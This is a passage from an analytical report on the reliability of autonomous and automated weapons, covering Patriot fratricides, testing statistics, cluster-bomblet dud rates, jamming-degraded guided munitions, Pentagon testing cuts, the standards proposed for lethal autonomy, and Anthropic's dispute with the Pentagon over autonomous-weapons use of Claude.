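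It was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the encrypted form of IFF, which had performed badly in many training exercises. Operational tests had also shown that the system tended to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and nobody had corrected that fault either. *Machine Failing* blames a development process that asked operators for their views only when it was too late to change the design.

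### Why nobody could do the job by hand

A ballistic missile approaching at 1,000 metres a second would arrive 60 seconds after radar detected it 60 kilometres away. If the interceptor needed 20 seconds to reach it, the crew would have 40 seconds to identify it and fire. If ten missiles arrived together, the crew would have four seconds for each. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode since 1992, yet he agrees that mass missile attacks require a high level of automation.

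None of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) credits the system with saving many lives. This is plausible, although nobody can know where each missile would have killed people.

Removing the automation would also have weakened the defence against missiles. After White's death the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to stop.

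The need for speed is a much weaker excuse for the attack on the Tornado. A jet flying at 250 metres a second takes four minutes to cover 60 kilometres, and this one was on its way to land. The Patriot crew believed they had a minute because the computer had wrongly labelled the jet as a missile about to hit them, and this left them too little time to discover the mistake.

### Whether the crews were a real safeguard

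People sometimes stopped the system from shooting at friendly aircraft. Riggs reports that at a battery about 100 miles south of Karbala, the display symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight changed to a missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time than the crews near Karbala. They checked the flight data and held fire. The next day, the screen at the battery that had shot White down showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the display.

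The crew that fired on the Tornado had no extra time and no reason to doubt what they saw. They formally made the decision, but they had little information beyond the label they were supposed to check, so *Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators would have greatly reduced the risk. Hawley puts more weight on training, which relied on rote drills, and writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Both are probably right, since a crew needs training to know what to check and time to check it.

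Long, quiet watches make supervision even harder. An Army general described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who rarely intervene lose track of the situation and are slow to take over when something goes wrong. Breaking Defense notes that Patriot shot down the F/A-18 even after the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. The standby order left a decision to the officer at the command centre, but he did not realise what his own order would do. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not aborting the missiles in flight, which would have required him to spot the error within seconds. Central Command decided against any punishment.

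More recent evidence suggests that training can reduce excessive trust in machines. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify pictures of aircraft, then received advice, sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst. They changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians of similar age and education, and nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. But the cadets had looked at each aircraft before they heard the advice, whereas a Patriot crew first sees a target as a symbol the computer has already assigned. Kahn and her colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more errors from excessive trust when their automated aid was consistently accurate.

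Distrusting an automated system can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to CSET, the ship's Aegis air defence system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The Navy trained its crews to rely on their own judgement far more than the Army did with Patriot, but that judgement failed under extreme stress.

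*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode, 2021) summarises a study of 28 air defence systems, which argues that decades of automation have gradually weakened human control over the use of force. The two Patriot cases support this concern, because a person took part in each decision to fire but had no effective way to catch the error.

### What changed afterwards

The head of the RAF's Strike Command, who reviewed the British board's findings, recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and modifying the Tornado so that any IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. The US Army improved the classification software and added satellite radios at battalion headquarters. These radios connect battalions with higher command, so they alone would not have replaced the equipment missing from the battery that hit the Tornado.

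The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, better IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley reports that the Army added checks before firing and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2017 Patriot units still needed the Air Force's permission to fire. But training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient.

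Hawley wrote in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. Misidentification also remains a problem beyond Patriot. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet, and Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that investigators blamed rushed training and failed equipment, among other things.

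## What tests can show about an autonomous weapon's reliability

Testing can reveal a serious fault. Operational tests before 2003, for example, showed that Patriot tended to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Showing that a fault is rare takes far more trials, because a weapon with a dangerous error rate can easily complete a few dozen without a mistake.

### How many flawless trials an army needs

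Suppose a weapon has a probability p of attacking the wrong thing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually want 95 per cent confidence, so they look for the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hundred clean trials rule out only error rates above about 3 per cent. Testers need 299 flawless trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 100, and 2,995 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. In *M85*, a study of cluster bomblets, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) also calculate how many trials are needed when some trials fail.

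| Failures during the test | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 100 | Trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. King and colleagues describe a test that continues to the next number of trials after a failure, but this gives a bad weapon extra chances to pass. If testers allow two extensions, a weapon with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 will pass about 9 per cent of the time instead of 5. Good weapons also often fail the test. A weapon that fails once in 200 trials, half the rate the standard allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

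Only attacks count as trials when measuring the wrong-target rate, because a drone that crashes in a field doesn't show what its software would have attacked. In Jajcay's record, 53 of every 100 sorties reached a target. At that rate, 2,995 attacks would take about 5,650 flights, or $2.5 million worth of guided FPVs at $450 each. An army can afford that for a cheap drone, but King and colleagues note that a large enough test would be prohibitively expensive for advanced munitions with their own sensors.

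### Sixteen combinations of weather, light and jamming

A clean run on summer days shows little about winter nights. If testers distinguish only day from night, clear air from fog, summer from snow, and jamming from no jamming, they have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 in each one separately takes

16 × 2,995 ≈ 48,000 trials

Ukraine uses about that many drones in a week, so suitable weather is harder to get than enough drones. At 100 attacks a night, testing the combination of darkness, fog, snow and jamming alone would take 30 suitable nights, and many test ranges don't get that many in a year.

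An army could instead spread 2,995 trials evenly over all 16 combinations. If the weapon made no errors, the trials would show that its average error rate is below 1 in 1,000. But each combination would have only about 187 trials, enough to rule out an error rate above 1.6 per cent, so the weapon could still be far worse than its average in the conditions where the army needs it.

A balanced test needs only 5,990 trials, an eighth of the 48,000, because each trial can count toward several conditions. Half the trials take place in fog, half at night, half over snow and half under jamming. If every trial succeeds, testers can put the error rate below 1 in 1,000 for each condition, averaged over the others. They can be less sure about combinations, where the limit is about 1 in 500 for any two conditions together and 1 in 125 for all four. Combinations can matter a great deal. A jammed drone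 may still be able to navigate by pictures over bare ground, and a drone over snow may be able to rely on its satellite signal, but snow and jamming together can send it to the wrong street.

Testers can also run recognition software on recorded video without flying. But 3,000 frames at 30 a second make only 100 seconds of video, and software that mistakes a tractor for a tank in one frame will probably do so in the next. If the 3,000 frames come from 30 flights, and the software tends to be right or wrong throughout a flight, they count as about 30 trials. Even if the software made no errors, testers could rule out only error rates above 10 per cent.

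Simulation can produce any weather and is good at finding faults, because one simulated failure is enough to show engineers where to look. It is much weaker evidence that faults are rare, because the simulator makes errors too. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the simulator's predictions are wrong, an army needs 2,995 live trials that all match them. Simulation therefore reduces live testing only if the army relies on it in conditions other than those of the trials. That is reasonable for predicting radio power, which falls with distance in a well-understood way, but riskier for simulating a lorry half covered in snow.

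*Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (Zhang, Furqan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 458 studies, in which modelling and simulation were among the most common methods. Safety received much less attention than reliability and performance, and the threat most often discussed was a lost network connection. This research is therefore more relevant to the mission success rate than to the wrong-target rate.

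### Why one accuracy figure means different things in different places

Because the wrong-target rate depends on what else is in view, even a well-tested accuracy figure can mislead an army that moves the weapon somewhere else. Take software that catches 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian ones for military, on a drone that attacks everything the software flags. Where there are 50 civilian vehicles for each military one, the share of attacks that hit military vehicles is

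0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 50 × 0.02) ≈ 49 per cent

Now suppose fog reduces the share of military vehicles the weapon identifies to 60 per cent and raises the share of civilian vehicles it mistakes for military ones to 5 per cent.

| Vehicles in the area | Correct attacks in clear air | Correct attacks in fog |
|---|---|---|
| 50 civilian for each military | 49% | 19% |
| Equal numbers | 98% | 92% |
| 10 military for each civilian | 99.8% | 99.2% |

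A manufacturer that tested the software on equal numbers of tanks and lorries could truthfully advertise that 98 per cent of its attacks were correct. But on a road with 50 civilian vehicles for each military one, about half of its attacks would hit civilians. Wood and colleagues argue that whether an army may use a weapon usually depends more on the context of use than on the system itself, and the same is true of the weapon's accuracy.

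For 99 per cent of attacks on such a road to be correct, the software could mistake no more than about 1 in 5,200 civilian vehicles for a target. To show this, testers would have to run about 15,600 civilian vehicles past the camera without a mistake, and another 15,600 in fog. They would need different vehicles at different angles, because repeated passes by the same vehicle would show very little.

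These figures cover only errors in identifying targets. If a person chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target, better recognition software would not have saved anyone there.

### How recognition changes in fog and unfamiliar places

Fog hides the details, such as a gun barrel, that distinguish tanks from lorries, so software misses tanks and also mistakes lorries for them. Unfamiliar objects cause errors even in clear air. Many recognition programs divide their confidence among the categories they learned in training. A program trained only on tanks, lorries and cars may label a combine harvester as a tank with high confidence, because it has no better category.

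An autonomous weapon's software may fail in unfamiliar conditions, and testers can easily overlook this weakness. Suppose developers have 10,000 pictures from 20 villages in summer and set 2,000 aside at random for testing. The software will have trained on the same villages, in the same season and perhaps on the same vehicles, so it will probably score well. Setting aside all the pictures from four of the villages gives a more realistic test, but still doesn't measure how well the software works in snow.

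*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies and concluded that AI systems can be "brittle", struggling with tasks even slightly different from those they were designed for. More than half of the studies are position papers, which argue a case, so the review supports this general warning better than it supports any particular error rate. It covers work only up to 2023, and recognition software has improved greatly since then, so its claim that people recognise objects better than AI may no longer hold in good conditions. But higher scores on familiar images are weak evidence that the software will work in fog. The guidance software that mistook puddles for vehicles in Ukraine is consistent with the warning, though that account gives no error rate either.

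### M85 bomblets: 1 per cent duds in tests, about 10 per cent in Lebanon

Even good tests can greatly underestimate how often a weapon will fail in combat, as they did with the M85, a cluster bomblet far simpler than an autonomous drone. Artillery shells scatter these small Israeli bomblets over a target, and a back-up fuze is supposed to destroy any that don't explode on impact. Norway had set a limit of 1 per cent duds, and in 2006 it fired 192 shells containing 9,408 M85s at a range in the mountains. According to King and colleagues, 104 failed to explode, or 1.11 per cent. Israel used M85s in southern Lebanon that same year, and the researchers estimate that around 10 per cent were duds there, with rates of 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent at the three sites with the best data.

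The Norwegian test was large enough to rule out a dud rate near 10 per cent under the test conditions. With 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets, the true rate was probably between about 0.9 and 1.3 per cent. Firing another 100,000 bomblets in the same way would only have given a more precise estimate of the dud rate on that test range.

The range was flat and covered in hard gravel, which sets off the main fuze reliably, so only 35 bomblets needed the back-up fuze. It failed in nine of them. If soft ground stopped the main fuze in one bomblet out of ten, and the back-up failed as often as it did in Norway, 2.6 per cent of all bomblets would become duds for that reason alone, compared with 0.1 per cent in the test.

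Soft ground can't fully explain the duds, because conditions in Lebanon were generally favourable. The Israeli bomblets were six or seven years older than the Norwegian ones. Israel also has guns with longer barrels, which can fire shells at higher speed and make them spin faster, and the Norwegian test had already shown that faster spin caused more duds.

Some test conditions were chosen for convenience. Norwegian testers stopped firing for a day when the wind rose above 20 knots, because the noise interfered with the microphones recording the explosions. In 1999 they had planted spruce trees on the range and concluded that vegetation made no difference, but in Lebanon many bomblets caught in olive trees, whose foliage is quite different.

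The average failure rate also depended on how the testers divided their shots between the two propellant charges. With the weaker charge, 0.92 per cent of bomblets failed, and with the stronger one, 1.47 per cent. Norway fired two-thirds of its bomblets with the weaker charge. If it had fired nine-tenths that way, the average would have been 0.98 per cent and the M85 would have met the limit. Britain combined a failure rate of 2.3 per cent from one trial with 0.74 per cent from acceptance tests and quoted 1.9 per cent.

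The Lebanese figures are less exact than the Norwegian ones because the researchers had to estimate from debris how many shells had landed. One of the study's publishers, Norwegian People's Aid, clears unexploded bombs and campaigns against cluster munitions. But the co-authors included the chief scientist of Norway's military research institute, and they excluded cases where a whole container of bomblets had failed to open properly. These uncertainties are too small to explain a ninefold gap.

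Norwegian People's Aid reissued its 2007 study *M85* in September 2025, after Lithuania had left the treaty banning cluster munitions. According to the notice at the front of the study, even a 1 per cent dud rate would have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon. The same arithmetic applies to drones, where a wrong-target rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 200 wrong strikes if there were 200,000 attacks a month.

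### Excalibur and GMLRS: accuracy that fell as Russia adapted

Unlike gravel and olive trees, an enemy adapts to a weapon. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS and by sensors that track its own movement. *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, describes a trial in Arizona in early 2014. The median miss was 2 metres, against a requirement of 10, and 97 per cent of shells worked. They were accurate enough with or without GPS jamming. In 2009, according to DOT&E's *Excalibur*, testers fired 28 shells of an older version, 26 of them under jamming, with an average miss of less than 10 metres.

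In early 2023 more than half of the Excalibur shells that Ukraine fired hit their targets, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post. Within months the figure was below 10 per cent, and Ukraine stopped using the shells. The assessments attributed the drop to Russian jamming, with the caution that crews fired far fewer shells in the later period and that nobody observed where many of them landed.

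In *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, Patt (2024) told a congressional committee that the shell's hit rate had fallen from 70 to 6 per cent in six weeks, crediting the figures to Jack Watling of RUSI. Defense One (2024) quotes him as saying that the decline took "a few months", which fits the Ukrainian assessments better. The pace is uncertain, but the sources agree that the shell became nearly useless.

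It is unclear why a shell that worked despite jamming in Arizona failed in Ukraine. Russian jamming may have started earlier in the shell's flight. If the shell's estimate of its speed is wrong by 1 metre a second, losing GPS five seconds before impact makes it miss by 5 metres, which meets the requirement, but losing GPS 30 seconds before impact makes it miss by 30 metres. Russian crews could also adjust their jammers after seeing where shells landed, whereas test crews had to work with the jammers and tactics they knew about in 2014.

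JDAMs, American bombs with satellite-guidance kits, reached Ukraine in February 2023 and within weeks were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. An upgrade arrived in May, Russia responded, and the hit rate reached a low in July. It still stayed above 60 per cent for much of the year. A bomb that misses by a kilometre may hit a house, so jamming can raise the wrong-target rate as well as lower the success rate.

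An army can't assume that a weapon will perform as well when it is launched differently. Nearly 90 per cent of the small GBU-39 bombs that Ukraine dropped from aircraft hit their targets, but Ukrainian officials said a ground-launched version was ineffective. DOT&E also reported that nine of 18 Excalibur shells of the older version failed when crews used one propellant charge, although the shells were reliable with two others.

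GMLRS, a guided rocket fired from HIMARS launchers, declined more slowly. Using Ukrainian military data, RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025) puts its hit rate at close to 70 per cent in 2022, around 30 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and often close to 8 per cent in 2025. RUSI attributes the fall to Russian air defences, which became able to track and shoot down the rockets, and says Ukraine can raise hit rates again with good intelligence and the right mix of weapons. The study focuses on missile defences and deliberately leaves jamming for a later paper, but jamming probably contributed too. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* says that electronic warfare matters particularly for GMLRS near the front, and Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that it could push the rockets 15 metres or more off target.

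The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that future attacks will resemble the trials. This is reasonable when failures come from worn fuzes, but not when an enemy studies the weapon. The enemy could try to fool recognition software by disguising tanks, or could drive civilian cars, as some Russian troops did at Pokrovsk.

Updating the software helps a weapon keep up with countermeasures. Patt told the committee that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieved about 50 per cent efficiency with their drones, while units that relied on companies struggled to reach 20 per cent. But an update can introduce new errors. Repeating 2,995 trials at 100 a day would take a month, and Patt says a new weapon performs at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. An army could test the new software overnight on recorded video and repeat live trials only for what had changed, but it would then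 be relying partly on tests of software it no longer used.

### The Pentagon's testing office after the 2025 cuts

Testing on this scale needs people to plan the trials and check the results. In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut DOT&E from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office lost fewer people than posts, because only 82 civilians and 12 military personnel were working there, as Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* reports. Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year and make the office more efficient, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

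The number of programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), which cited a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Even so, each authorised civilian post now covers nearly six programmes, up from about two. The review, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Robert Behler, who ran the testing office during the first Trump administration, had also doubted that 30 people could do the work, CBS News reported.

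DOT&E gives a more positive account of its work in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), where its acting director wrote that the office had continued its mission to ensure adequate testing. The GAO's assessment deserves more weight because its auditors interviewed the office's staff and were not judging their own work.

New weapons that reach the forces quickly may get the least independent scrutiny. In February 2026, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast-track route. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests, Military Times reported. In July 2025, the office also stopped overseeing the GPS programme as a whole but kept some parts under review, according to its *Global Positioning System (GPS) Enterprise*.

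The army, navy and air force still have their own test teams, which could run thousands of drone trials. But the service that wants a weapon would then have more say over the test's weather, terrain and number of civilian vehicles. Norway's average shows how much such choices can matter. Combining results from different programmes may also be difficult. A contractor holds the office's digital test data, and the GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository.

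## What states, armies and critics require before a machine may decide to kill

Tests can estimate how often a weapon attacks the wrong target, but not what error rate is acceptable. The main US policy on autonomous weapons sets no maximum rate, and neither does the text that governments have been drafting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. People who want a standard disagree about what it should measure, and some people think no measurement could justify letting a machine decide to kill.

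### As good as the soldier it replaces

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues that armies may use autonomous weapons once the weapons follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) gives several reasons why they could. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. It doesn't panic or take revenge, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin also cites a US Army survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or their property. He did not think existing weapons met his standard, and in 2013 he supported a moratorium until they did.

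His argument is strongest where soldiers behave badly. Software that blocked attacks on civilians might have saved the people whom Russian FPV pilots hunted in southern Ukraine, whereas better cameras would not have. But the army installs the software, so commanders who tolerate such attacks can leave that block out, and a program will never disobey an unlawful order, as a soldier sometimes does.

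Arkin's standard also needs a human wrong-target rate to compare with, and no army has published one for drone pilots. The fairest comparison may not be with a pilot alone anyway, because an army can have a pilot check the software's choices. In the earlier example of a road with 50 civilian vehicles for each military one, software that caught 95 per cent of military vehicles and mistook 2 per cent of civilian ones was right in about 49 per cent of its attacks. If a pilot with live video rejects 80 per cent of the wrong selections and 10 per cent of the right ones, the share of correct attacks becomes

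(0.95 × 0.9) ÷ (0.95 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.02 × 0.2) ≈ 81 per cent

The gain depends on the pilot having time and independent information, which the Patriot crews of 2003 mostly lacked.

An autonomous weapon that attacks wrong targets less often than the average pilot could still harm more civilians in total, because an army that no longer needs a pilot for each drone can launch more of them. If 2 per cent of piloted attacks hit wrong targets, 1,000 attacks produce 20 wrong strikes, while 5,000 autonomous attacks at half that rate produce 50. Software errors are also less varied than human ones. If one pilot mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, the next may not, but every drone running the same program is likely to repeat the mistake.

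Russia has made a version of Arkin's argument in Geneva. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce harm, but gave no figures.

### A maximum wrong-target rate

A fixed limit, such as one wrong target per 1,000 attacks, would avoid the comparison with soldiers and give testers a clear basis for failing a weapon. Norway could tell that the M85 bomblet had missed its standard because the standard set a numerical limit of at most 1 per cent duds.

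A limit for an autonomous weapon would have to specify how many civilians are nearby, because the rate depends on the place as well as the machine. Showing that a weapon meets a strict limit in every kind of weather would also take tens of thousands of trials.

A count of wrong targets does not measure how serious each error is. Suppose two weapons each make 1,000 attacks. One mistakenly hits ten empty lorries, and the other mistakenly hits five buses with 40 people aboard each. A limit of 0.7 per cent on wrong targets would ban the first weapon and allow the second, although the second endangers 200 people.

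The law of armed conflict doesn't set an error rate either. It forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander might lawfully accept some risk to a nearby house to stop a missile launcher, but not to destroy one motorcycle. A single permitted rate would be too strict for the launcher or too loose for the motorcycle. It could still serve as a minimum standard that a weapon must meet before anyone considers a particular attack, because a commander can't weigh civilian harm without estimating how often the weapon goes wrong.

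### Limits on place, time and target

An army can also make a weapon safer by restricting its use. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva, suggested limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. It also proposed that users be able to deactivate weapons in time or that weapons disable themselves.

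Time limits can reduce the risk a great deal without any improvement in the software. Suppose 30 civilian cars an hour use a road, and a drone's software mistakes 1 per cent of them for military vehicles. In ten minutes it sees five cars, and the chance that it mistakes at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5 per cent

In six hours it sees 180, and the chance is 84 per cent. Limiting the number of attacks reduces the damage further, because a single-use drone can make only one mistake, while a robot with a machine gun can make many.

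A drone has to know where it is to stay inside its assigned area. Jamming is the main reason for letting drones choose targets, and it also makes a boundary on a map harder to enforce. A timer works without a satellite signal, so it can disarm the drone after a set number of minutes, but by then the drone may be over a village outside its area.

Restrictions on target type also have a military drawback. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to allow autonomous attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike, which a tank would not do. But many of the Russian soldiers who entered Pokrovsk came in ordinary cars, which an autonomous drone could not attack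 under this rule. An army that accepted the rule would spare civilian cars but lose some real targets, and the enemy would have a reason to use more cars.

### What the commander can foresee

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) bases its position mainly on the duties of people who plan and launch attacks. They must be able to tell military targets from civilian ones, take precautions and judge the likely civilian harm beforehand. But users of autonomous weapons probably "will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where", according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

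This is a demand for predictability, which is different from reliability. A landmine can work every time someone steps on it, but the soldier who laid it can't predict who that will be. An artillery crew knows roughly where a shell will land, even if half its shells fail.

A weapon with predictable errors can be safer to use than one with a lower average error rate. Suppose one drone attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time in fog and never in clear air. If a tenth of its attacks take place in fog, its average error rate is 2 per cent, and a commander can cut that to zero by waiting for clear weather. A second drone attacks the wrong target 1 per cent of the time for reasons nobody understands, so the commander cannot lower that rate by choosing when to launch.

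Commanders have never known exactly what each shell would hit, so the standard can't require certainty, but it is hard to decide how much uncertainty is too much. Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye told the experts that references to control and human judgement should not mean constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Both positions would let a commander approve a search area and let the drone choose the targets. That may be reasonable for a ten-minute search over open ground, but a commander who approves a day-long search of a city can foresee very little.

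Software that keeps learning after launch would make the commander's job even harder. Lundgren and Wood write that armies almost certainly could not test such systems as the rules for fielding weapons require. The December draft would also have prohibited weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human involvement, including by learning in real time.

### Why some people reject any threshold

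Some critics would object to letting a machine decide to kill a person even if it never hit the wrong one. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in a 2013 report that such decisions might be an affront to human dignity, because a machine can't understand what it means to take a life or show mercy.

The usual reply is that the victim of an artillery shell gets no individual consideration either. If human pilots would kill ten civilians in a month of fighting and an autonomous system would kill five while achieving the same military result, rejecting the system would mean five more civilian deaths. Defenders of a complete ban then have to argue that the manner of death can matter more than the number of deaths. Some accept that. Others answer that nobody can show in advance that the system would kill only five, which is again a question of reliability.

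The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised a related objection about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that if a truly autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it might be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. This seems less of a problem for today's drones, because a commander who chooses to launch one with a known error rate over a crowded road can be held responsible for that choice. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody measured the error rate, or when the drone leaves no record of what it identified.

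The Red Cross and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) both want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, though the Red Cross relies heavily on practical arguments. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of illegal attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces and armed groups to misuse them. A sufficiently good machine could in principle resolve the concern about illegal attacks, although recognising a surrender takes more than spotting raised hands. Greater accuracy would not prevent misuse, because it would also make the weapons more useful to criminals.

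The proposed ban covers weapons that a person's presence triggers or whose target description represents people. It would not cover a drone that hunts tanks, even though tanks have crews. The ban would therefore prevent some of the hardest recognition mistakes, but machines could still kill soldiers.

### What the United States requires

The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09, combines parts of several of these standards. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". A commander can exercise that judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the time, so a person doesn't have to approve every target.

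The directive also requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, which would be demanding if testers took it literally. Weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or ask the operator for new instructions. A drone that has lost its link to jamming can't ask, so it would have to stop.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before full development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the forces receive it. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or mass attacks and do not target people. The exemption makes sense for missile defences, which have only seconds to react, but Patriot, one such system, has shot down two friendly aircraft. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior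 review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

Lawyers check whether an army could use a new weapon lawfully, and in which circumstances. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states that joined the protocol to conduct this review. The United States did not join but conducts reviews under its own policy. Reviewers normally ask whether a weapon has any lawful use, so one with poor recognition software might be approved for use at sea or against isolated radars. The conditions attached to an approval are therefore as important as the approval itself. Governments rarely publish reviews. A drone whose software changes every few weeks may need them far more often than a new tank. The December draft proposed a further review whenever a modification significantly affected how a weapon selected targets.

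By late September 2026, the Pentagon had not published the directive update that the White House had ordered, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Washington Post report.

### Ukraine's rule and the argument from necessity

Ukraine's official position in August 2026 was that it did not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Small Wars Journal adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Taken literally, this ban would cover the terminal guidance that Ukraine buys in large numbers, so it presumably applies to the decision to attack and not to steering the weapon.

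Ukrainians have talked for years about relaxing the rule. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital technology, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". In the same report, a Ukrainian drone officer said commanders still prohibited them but he did not know what would happen later. Fedorov has since described tests in occupied Crimea, which fit the official position only if testing a weapon in a war zone doesn't count as fielding it.

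The military argument for relaxing the rule is simple. If jammers cut the link before a pilot can see the target, a piloted drone has no chance of hitting it, and even a poor autonomous drone has some. Say each autonomous drone succeeds 30 per cent of the time, which is the most that the 2024 test near Chasiv Yar could support. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give a

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent

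chance of at least one hit. The soldiers whom a surviving tank would have attacked have an obvious interest in that difference, and a rule that protects civilians by leaving those soldiers undefended has a cost in lives too.

But military necessity doesn't cancel the rest of the law. Courts after the Second World War rejected the claim that it could excuse breaking the laws of war, which were already written with military needs in mind. A more valuable target can justify more risk to nearby civilians, but not the use of a weapon that can't tell them from soldiers. The necessity argument is persuasive when the drone attacks a column of tanks in an evacuated field, because the software has almost nothing else to hit. On the civilian road in the earlier example, the same drone would hit civilians in about half its attacks, however badly the army needed the strike.

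Crews usually have alternatives to an autonomous strike, such as fibre-optic cable, a relay, artillery or a preset aiming point. These cost money and sometimes fail, so an army may believe it has no alternatives left when it could still use more expensive ones. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders under such pressure may come to treat removing people from the decision as a practical necessity before their governments approve it, and it recommends written guidance on when they may do so. Such guidance would be most useful if it listed the alternatives a crew must try first.

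### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the AI model Claude, refused to let the Pentagon use the model for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that they needed oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

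The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. The Pentagon did not claim that Claude was reliable enough for such weapons. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of the company's products in defence work.

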